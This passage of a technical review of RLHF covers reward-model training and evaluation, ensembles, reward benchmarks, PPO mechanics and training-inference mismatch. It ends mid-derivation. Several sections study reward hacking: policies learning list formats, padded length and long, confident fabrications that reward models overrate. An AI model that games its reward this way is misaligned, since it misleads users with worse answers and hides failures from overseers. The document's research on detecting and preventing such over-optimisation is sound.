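The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, so it can already process prompts and responses. Only the output layer is new, a single linear unit with small random weights. To score a response, the program feeds in the prompt and response and reads the unit's output at the last token, an end-of-text marker. Each output depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole response. The loss ignores the outputs at earlier positions. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the unit produced −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end marker, so the summary's score was 0.65.

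Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, which gives about 1,450 updates in one epoch. A single epoch is customary because the labels are noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree with each other on only 60–75% of comparisons. After one pass, many of the comparisons with a high loss are labelling mistakes or matters of taste, and the loss is steepest on these. With further passes, the model can lower its training loss by memorising them, while its accuracy on new comparisons falls.

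In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this custom with a sweep of training runs. Most runs started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Two three-epoch runs show how much the result depends on other choices. The Tülu data consists of about 270,000 comparison pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data consists of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The scores are from the team's own benchmark, where random guessing would score about 25.

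| Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

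At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the reward model worse. At the two lower rates, a second epoch on the Tülu data added about 3 points and a third added nothing. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate, which mattered more than the number of epochs. The best and worst runs on the Tülu model and data were almost 14 points apart. The effects in the last two rows are too small to trust, since reward models that Malik and colleagues trained twice with the same listed settings differed by about one point. One epoch is a safe default, but a baseline with an untuned reward-model learning rate could be much worse than necessary.

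### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Huang and colleagues measured it in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a now-dated family of open models, and averaged the results over four seeds.

| Test | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation comparisons | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
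| Annotation batch 11 | 0.508 | 0.603 | 0.653 |
| Annotation batch 13 | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.627 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.767 |

An accuracy of 0.689 is about the same as the rate at which people agree with each other. Accuracy also held up on news articles, which none of the models was trained on.

The annotation batches are groups of comparisons that OpenAI collected at different times. The 1-billion-parameter model, the smallest of the three, did no better than chance on batch 11 but was the most accurate on batch 13, so researchers who validated on batch 13 alone would have picked it. The difference between batches may be partly due to who wrote the summaries. The writers included both models and people, and the training comparisons cover 47 pairings of writers, while the validation comparisons cover 241. Overall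 accuracy is therefore an average over easy and hard pairings.

Huang and colleagues also broke accuracy down by the labelers' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest model reached 0.765 on comparisons marked 9 and 0.795 on those marked 1. They found the high accuracy at 1 puzzling, but the scale probably ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so both ends marked confident judgements and the middle marked close calls. Consistent with this, accuracy was lowest near the middle, at 0.589 and 0.581 for ratings of 4 and 6.

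Calibration is a stricter test than accuracy because it checks the size of the score differences as well as their direction. If a reward model is well calibrated, people prefer the response it scores higher in 69% of the pairs whose scores differ by 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that their models' accuracy rose with the score difference but did not match the logistic curve expected of a calibrated model. They suspect the mismatch comes from the varied validation set.

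Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs as a check from outside the dataset. The two larger models agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. The smallest agreed with it less often than chance, even though it matched the human labels 63% of the time. They conclude that the smallest model had learned different preferences, which its accuracy on the human labels alone would not have revealed.

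### Equal accuracy, different policies

Validation comparisons usually resemble the training comparisons, but during training the policy drifts towards kinds of text that no labeler compared. Two reward models can rank the validation comparisons similarly and still score this new text differently.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured this. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds. For summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

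Best-of-n sampling shows how much such models differ in use. A fixed language model writes n responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without any reinforcement learning. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same one 40% of the time. Two that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed 57% of the time. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

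Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the top few summaries may be equally good. But Eisenstein and colleagues also had the reward models score each other's picks. With 64 candidates, a reward model scored its own pick 2.2 points above a single random summary on average, while models with other pretraining seeds scored the same pick only 1.7 points above, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to one reward model. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's own summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

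Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Two reward models could rank four answers in the same order, one with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their accuracy would be identical, but under the same KL penalty the first would reward the policy much less for changing. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the result of RLHF depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives a policy's answers to the same prompt.

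Training several reward models and keeping the one with the best validation result may not prevent over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models that differed only in their seed and used each for best-of-n sampling. The model with the highest validation loss showed no over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that validation loss can be misleading.

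Repeating only the PPO run with new seeds understates the uncertainty in a baseline's results, because all the runs share one reward model and its errors. Retraining the reward model as well would show how much of a method's lead depends on those errors.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models at once, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human labelers. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels, in some runs after flipping 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

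The team combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The second and third are conservative, because a response does well only if every model in the ensemble scores it highly. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The conservative methods showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative methods prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. Ensembles of four models did almost as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

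The 75% figure overstates the benefit. In the same noisy runs, the gold model preferred the ensembles' answers to a single reward model's only about 58% of the time. A percentage gain in reward has no fixed meaning, since adding a constant to every score changes the percentage but not the win rate.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for their summary and dialogue tasks and got more modest results. A larger reward model judged their best-of-64 summaries against the SFT model's. The win rate was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in pretraining seed. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may have shared some of their errors, but ensembles also did better than single models when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge.

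Some errors were common to all members of an ensemble, so the ensembles didn't catch them. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

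The two studies probably disagree because their errors came from different sources. Randomly flipped labels have no pattern, so ensemble members can fit them differently and their mistakes can cancel out. But if people slightly prefer longer summaries, every member learns that preference, and the policy exaggerates it. Ensembles therefore reduce the effect of a reward model's seed but can't be relied on to correct a bias in the comparisons.

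Pretraining five models is too expensive for most researchers, and even five fine-tuned copies use a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less memory, a single model with three output units, which performed about as well as three separate reward models in a simulation with PPO. It needed only one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model. But sharing nearly all the weights should limit how much the outputs can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built from separate LoRA matrices resisted reward hacking better than multiple output units did.

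### Benchmarks and their reproducibility

Researchers who don't want to train a reward model can download one, and benchmarks help them choose. *RewardBench* (2024) is the most widely used. It has 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Its basic measure is accuracy, the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the chosen response higher.

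Even this simple measurement can be hard to repeat. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the developers of the benchmark's software investigate a complaint from a user who had tested one reward model on another preference dataset. The model's accuracy was 0.429, 0.476 or 0.480 depending on whether the program processed one, two or three examples at a time, a setting that should affect only speed.

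The developers found several causes. One type of model handled batches wrongly and gave five identical copies of a text scores between −1.98 and −2.74. Some software cut off the end of long responses, including the marker where the program reads the score. The user had also formatted the conversations differently from how the model expected them. Low-precision arithmetic added small errors, which matter most when the chosen and rejected scores are close, as they were for this model, with an average gap of about 0.09.

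With corrected formatting and handling of long texts, the model's accuracy stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 for batch sizes from 1 to 20. A much better model's accuracy still ranged from 0.764 to 0.776. According to Interconnects, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind. This error is about as large as the 2-point gap between Huang and colleagues' two bigger models, so small differences between reward models from separate papers mean little.

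### Predicting the quality of the trained policy

More seriously, a reward model with a higher benchmark score may not produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly in response to such doubts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, which reward models are less likely to have trained on. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and scores are about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

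PPO gave very different results. The team trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so its values can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tülu, trained on Tülu or both sets of comparisons | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
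| Based on Tülu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Tülu, trained only on Skywork comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, reward models almost 19 points apart on the benchmark led to policies within about one point of each other. These reward models include the one apparently ruined by three epochs at the highest learning rate, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark but led to a policy that scored 60.2. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint over a variety of hyperparameters for each policy. This may have hidden some differences, since a run with a weak reward model can still produce a good policy if stopped early.

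The reward models with the highest benchmark scores, in the last row, barely improved the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model from the policy's SFT model, though both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Trying a second value of beta did not close the gap. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. The team found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, but did not establish that this causes the poor PPO results.

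Other accuracy benchmarks gave the same misleading ranking. Malik and colleagues therefore advise researchers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own SFT model, rather than download the reward model. A benchmark score is useful for detecting a broken reward model, such as one trained on flipped labels, but it is a poor way to choose between two that work.

Newer benchmarks are designed to predict more than this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies, but a measure that also considered the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality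 on one dataset. Each paper proposes the measure that did best in its own tests, and neither shows that its measure would predict PPO results for a different policy or set of prompts.

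## Reinforcement learning with PPO

The reward model gives one score to a whole response, but the policy chooses each token separately. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) must use that single score to determine which tokens to make more probable, while keeping each change to the policy small. The algorithm dates from 2017, and its inventors tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which reviews the field by statistical standards, still treats PPO as an important baseline in open alignment work and lists the amount of computing it requires among its drawbacks.

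PPO takes a lot of computing resources, partly because it keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model, which predicts the remaining reward at each token. Training updates only the policy and the value model, but it also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages for both. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory, even on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

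### One iteration

PPO repeats the same cycle until training ends:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program records the probability of every token it drew.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The program compares the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's and subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
4. From the value model's predictions, the program estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went after that token than expected.
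5. The program updates the policy and the value model on this batch several times, then throws the batch away and starts again with the updated policy.

The program reuses each batch because writing responses is slow.

#### The reward for each token

Write y₁ to y_T for the tokens of a response, and sₜ for the prompt plus all the tokens before yₜ. The reward for token t is

rₜ = −β × ln(π_old(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)), plus the score R if t = T.

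Here π_old is the policy that wrote the response, π_ref is the reference model, β is the KL coefficient and R is the reward model's score for the whole response. The logarithm is the log-ratio from the first section. Each token's reward includes that token's share of the penalty, but only the last token's reward includes the score.

For example, if a three-token response has a score of 1.0, a β of 0.05 and log-ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the token rewards are −0.01, −0.02 and 1.005. The last reward is the score plus a bonus of 0.005, which is added because the policy gave that token a lower probability than the reference model did.

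#### The advantages

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these rewards into advantages. It starts from a one-step surprise at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and adds up the surprises from that token onwards with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + … , ending at token T.

V(sₜ) is the value model's prediction just before token t, and the value after the last token is zero. A discount factor γ (gamma) below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language models usually use 1, so late rewards count in full. λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later terms get in the sum.

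Suppose the value model predicted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three tokens, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The calculation starts at the last token and works backwards.

| Token | Reward | Value | One-step surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.005 | 0.8 | 1.005 − 0.8 = 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.02 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.28 | 0.28 + 0.95 × 0.205 = 0.475 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.3 | −0.01 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.19 | 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.475 = 0.641 |

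All three advantages are positive, so PPO makes all three tokens more probable. The first token gets the most credit because the value model's prediction was lowest at that point.

With λ at 0, each advantage is only the one-step surprise (0.19, 0.28 and 0.205), so it includes the full error in the value model's next prediction. With λ at 1, each advantage is the total remaining reward minus the current prediction, which gives 0.675, 0.485 and 0.205. This avoids relying on later predictions, but each token then gets credit or blame for chance differences in the tokens sampled after it. The first problem is called bias and the second variance, and λ trades one against the other.

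The value model's target at each token is its old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 0.941, 0.975 and 1.005 in this example. Its loss is the squared difference between its new prediction and that target.

#### The clipped update

The policy update maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ), where ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ).

π is the policy as it stands partway through the updates, so ρ measures how much a token's probability has changed since the batch was written. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

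At the first update every ratio is 1. Suppose that after a few updates the probability of the second token has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.475 = 0.617 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.475 = 0.570. PPO uses the smaller one, which is the clipped term. This term doesn't depend on the current policy, so its gradient is zero, and it neither raises the token's probability further nor pulls the ratio back to 1.2.

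If the advantage had been −0.475, the two terms would have been −0.617 and −0.570. The unclipped term, −0.617, would have been the smaller, so the update would still have lowered the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops updates from pushing a probability further in the direction it has already moved, but still lets them reverse a mistaken change.

Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. Because that version changes with each batch, small permitted steps can add up to a large change over thousands of batches. Only the KL penalty measures this total change, by comparing the policy with the original supervised fine-tuned model.

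### The settings

Huang and colleagues took their PPO settings from OpenAI's summarisation work and changed only the learning rate.

| Setting | Value | What it controls | How a bad value tends to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | Total number of responses written, about 8.6 passes over the prompts | Too many: score still rising while KL climbs steeply. Too few: score still rising, KL low |
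| Learning rate | 0.000003, falling linearly | Size of each update | Too high: sudden jumps in KL and response length. Too low: flat score |
| Batch size | 512 | Responses per iteration | Too small: jagged score and KL curves |
| Update passes | 4 | Times the program reuses each batch | Too many: a growing share of clipped tokens, KL rising in bursts |
| Policy clip (ε) | 0.2 | Change in a token's probability per batch | Too wide: as for a high learning rate. Too narrow: many clipped tokens, slow progress |
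| Value clip | 0.2 | Change in a value prediction per batch | Too narrow: value loss falls slowly |
| Value coefficient | 0.1 | Weight of the value loss next to the policy loss | Too low: value loss stays high |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.05 | Pull towards the reference model | Too low: KL runs away. Too high: KL near zero, flat score |
| Discount (γ) | 1.0 | Weight of later rewards | Too low: responses get shorter |
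| GAE λ | 0.95 | How far ahead advantages look | Too low for long responses: slow or unstable learning |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Randomness in drawing tokens | Too low: near-identical responses, little to learn from. Too high: incoherent text, low scores |

These settings give about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. The last column is based mostly on how the algorithm works, since Huang and colleagues ran no sweep over these values. The curves are also ambiguous, because a runaway KL can come from the learning rate, the clip range, β or a long run. Good settings don't guarantee a good run either, since these same settings produced two badly over-optimised policies at the smallest model size.

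The value coefficient probably matters less than its place in the table suggests, because Adam-family optimisers rescale each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor on the loss. The coefficient has more effect in programs where the policy and the value model share weights.

### Early tests of what keeps PPO stable

In 2023, few people outside the large laboratories had made PPO work on a language model, and little public guidance existed on which of its many optional parts were necessary. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, tried these parts one at a time in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on about 28,000 prompts, some testing helpfulness and some harmlessness.

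With plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, as in a healthy run, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring answers to be better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure the team calls pattern collapse.

The reward curve could not show this because it plots the reward model's own scores. Zheng and colleagues had examined the test comparisons where their reward models' scores differed most from human preferences. The Chinese model gave higher scores to noticeably longer responses that made up facts, and the English model gave lower scores to responses that admitted to lacking information. A policy that learns to write long, confident fabrications will get steadily higher scores from such models. The collapsed policies did write longer responses, and with lower perplexity, meaning that they gave higher probability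 to the tokens they wrote.

Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring response length, perplexity and the KL divergence from the reference model, which all changed visibly when the answers got worse. They used these three metrics to compare the following measures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Same collapse as plain PPO |
| Normalising rewards and cutting off extremes | Steadier, but some settings only delayed the collapse |
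| Doing the same to advantages | Similar effect, harder to tune |
| KL penalty at each token, with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
| Bonus for spreading probability over more tokens (entropy bonus) | Worked only with exact tuning; a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
| Different clip ranges for ρ | Little effect, and no substitute for the KL penalty |
| Limiting the overall gradient size | No clear difference |
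| Starting the value model from the reward model or the SFT model | Similar results in the end |
| Training the value model alone before PPO starts | Steadier |
| Skipping SFT | The policy lost much of its language ability |

The team combined the measures that helped into a recipe called PPO-max, which trained stably for 10,000 steps. Human judges compared its English version with the SFT model. On harmlessness prompts, they chose PPO-max 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness prompts, they chose PPO-max 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%.

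The comparisons in the table are good evidence about how to avoid collapse but weak evidence about how to get the best answers. They rest on training curves from one model size, and the team stopped many runs once the curves had diverged. Zheng and colleagues report no human ratings for the individual measures and acknowledge that they aimed at stability more than at final performance.

### The value model on long responses

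By 2025 much of the published work on PPO had moved to training models on math problems. A rule-based checker replaced the reward model, and responses grew from a few dozen tokens to thousands because the models reason at length before answering. Settings that had worked for summaries failed on these longer responses, mostly because of problems with the value model.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With the usual settings, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The model trained with plain PPO solved 5.6% of the test problems.

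They traced the collapse to the common practice of initializing the value model from the reward model. A reward model's output is meaningful only at the end of a response, while a value model must predict the final reward at every token. In the summary described earlier, the reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 just before the end marker and 0.65 at the marker itself. With these as the value model's starting predictions, λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the first token would get an advantage of about 5.5 and the token before the marker about 0.4. Early tokens therefore get much higher advantages than late ones, whatever the response contains. Programs usually subtract the average from the advantages before the update, so the late tokens' advantages can become negative, which teaches the policy to avoid those tokens by writing shorter responses.

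The remedy was to freeze the policy, generate responses with it, and train the value model on the actual outcomes before starting PPO. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps.

This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that value pretraining helps, but not their finding that the starting point makes little difference in the end. The most likely reason for the mismatch is length. Huang and colleagues also started from the reward model, but their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the bias had less room to build up and the value model had time to correct it.

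#### How far ahead to look

The usual λ of 0.95 also fails for long responses, because the weight on a surprise shrinks by 5% with each token. For the first token of a 53-token summary, the surprise at the end has a weight of about 0.07. At a distance of 100 tokens the weight is 0.006, and at 1,000 it is effectively zero. The training signal for early tokens then depends entirely on the value model's predictions. The value model's targets use the same sum, so it is trained mostly on its own predictions.

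Yuan and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the value model's targets and a separate λ for the policy's advantages.

| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

They credit the separation itself with a gain from 29.4% to 41.9%. But the run labelled as lacking it matches the last row of this table on three of the four reported measures, so it is probably the same run, with λ at 1 for both models. If so, the gain shows how much the score drops when the policy's λ is too high, and it is not evidence about the value model's targets.

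*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives better evidence. It adds seven changes to plain PPO and then removes them one by one. One change sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × l), where l is the response length in tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The scores are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Recipe | Score |
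|---|---|
| Full recipe | 60 |
| One response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| No extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Loss averaged within each response first, so that tokens in long ones count less | 53 |
| Upper clip limit of 0.2 instead of 0.28 | 46 |
| λ that ignores length | 45 |
| No separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| No value pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The largest drops involve the value model. The full recipe scored 60–61 in each of three repeats, so even the smaller drops exceed that variation, although a test of 30 problems is limited evidence. The drops can't be read as separate contributions because they add up to 123 points, while the full recipe beats plain PPO by only 55.

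The clip range also mattered more here than it had for Zheng and colleagues. With an upper limit of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, so rare but useful tokens are slow to become more likely. Raising only the upper limit lets their probabilities increase further before clipping.

#### Plain PPO that works

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that plain PPO can handle long reasoning. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain PPO and a simple check for correct answers, and the model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024. The *VAPO* team's plain PPO run, which started from the same pretrained model, scored 5.

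The two teams used different training data, so settings may not explain the whole gap. But the settings differ in exactly the places where Yuan and colleagues found problems. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1 and started the value model from the pretrained language model with a random output layer, so training didn't have to undo what a reward model had learned. They used each batch of 8,192 responses for one policy update and 12 value-model updates. In a separate comparison, updating the policy only once per batch worked better than reusing the batch. A researcher who took 5 as PPO's score on this task would have concluded that almost any competing method was a major improvement.

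Hu and colleagues also found that a λ of 1 worked better than 0.95, which led to slow learning and unstable response lengths. Yuan and colleagues had found that 1 was the worst choice for the policy. The results may be compatible. Hu and colleagues describe a single λ, so lowering it probably also made the value model's targets worse. Their very large batches would also have averaged out much of the noise from a λ of 1. Neither team tested these explanations. Researchers have not settled on one setting, but 1 remains in use. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a more accurate value model for reasoning, keeps both γ and λ at 1 in its main experiments.

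#### What changed after 2023

Zheng and colleagues considered SFT indispensable, but Hu and colleagues and the *VAPO* team both started PPO from a pretrained model without it. Newer pretrained models probably make this possible. Hu and colleagues noticed that theirs often wrote in the requested format before PPO began.

The KL penalty, which is central to PPO-max, has also become optional for such tasks. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open reasoning projects, lists several that dropped it and two that kept it, and both groups got good results. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that a policy can't exploit a rule-based checker as it can a learned reward model. That argument doesn't justify dropping the penalty when a reward model supplies the score, which was the case Zheng and colleagues studied.

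Because PPO has so many parts that can vary, "PPO baseline" can refer to quite different setups. The table compares four of the works above with *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), another study of reasoning.

| Work | Policy learning rate | Value learning rate | λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.0000005 | 0.00000165 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
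| *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* | 0.0000002 | 0.000002 | 0.95 | 0.05 at the start |
| Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 1.0 | 0 |

The policy's learning rate varies fifteenfold. Four of the five setups give the value model a higher rate than the policy, by a factor of 2 to 10. *VAPO* does the same, on the grounds that the value model has to keep up with a changing policy. This is plausible, but the paper's ablations did not vary either learning rate.

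### When generation and training software disagree

PPO's formulas assume that the policy that generated a batch is the same as the policy at the start of the update. In current training systems, the two often differ even when their weights are identical. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses and separate training software such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. The two use different low-level routines and sometimes different numerical precision. They also add numbers in different orders, which can change the total slightly because computers round after each addition. As a result, the same weights produce different token probabilities in the two systems.

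Most of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference in token probability within each batch. For a few tokens, however, the difference reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. At some positions, the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

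Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.20, and the training software gives it 0.26. If the program uses 0.20 as the old probability in PPO's ratio, ρ is 1.3 before the first update. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping at 0.2 then blocks learning from it. If the program recomputes the old probability with the training software, ρ starts at 1 as it should, but the batch still contains the token less often than the training software's probabilities imply.

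The standard correction multiplies the token's term in the objective by a weight,

w = π_train(yₜ | sₜ) / π_infer(yₜ | sₜ),

with both probabilities taken at the old weights. In the example w is 1.3. *QaRL* (2026) stresses that w and ρ do separate jobs: w corrects for the software, and ρ tracks how far the updates have moved the policy. A few extreme tokens could produce enormous weights, so programs limit them. Truncated importance sampling caps w at a maximum, while masked importance sampling discards samples whose weight is too large.

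These weights leave two problems. One, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, is that each token's weight corrects for the choice of that token but not for the probability of having reached that point in the response. Small differences multiply from token to token. If the training software made every token 0.1% more probable than the inference engine did, a 1,000-token response would be 2.7 times as probable.

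The other is what *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the deployment gap. Training improves the policy as the training software computes it, but users get the version that the inference engine computes. Reweighting the gradient can't close that gap. The paper argues for removing the mismatch at its source by using FP16, a 16-bit number format with more precision than the usual bfloat16 but a smaller range. Another approach, from Thinking Machines, is to write the low-level routines so that their results don't depend on how many requests the engine processes together.

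*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates rounding from other sources of mismatch that need different repairs. Some engines draw only from the most probable tokens but report each token's probability as if every token had been available, and the repair is to report the probabilities actually used. Rounding differences stay roughly constant during training, but a third source of mismatch grows with every update in systems where the inference engine keeps generating text with older weights. Some methods also reweight to correct for this lag, and one lowers the learning rate when the reweighted batch contains too few useful samples.

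This research concerns long reasoning responses, often with methods that have no value model, and the problem should be milder for short responses. With the same 0.1% difference per token, the probability of a 53-token summary would be off by only about 5%. Huang and colleagues also used the same software library for generation and training, which removes much of the mismatch but slows generation. A group that repeats their recipe with a separate, faster inference engine changes the algorithm slightly, even if it copies every setting.

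## The KL penalty, training length and over-optimisation

The KL coefficient, beta, and the length and speed of training mainly determine how far PPO moves the policy over a whole run. If the policy moves too little, it gains little over the SFT model, but if it moves too far it becomes over-optimised, meaning its answers get worse while their reward scores keep rising.

### The best policy for a given beta

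RLHF trains the policy to maximise its expected reward minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. To find the policy that maximises it, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

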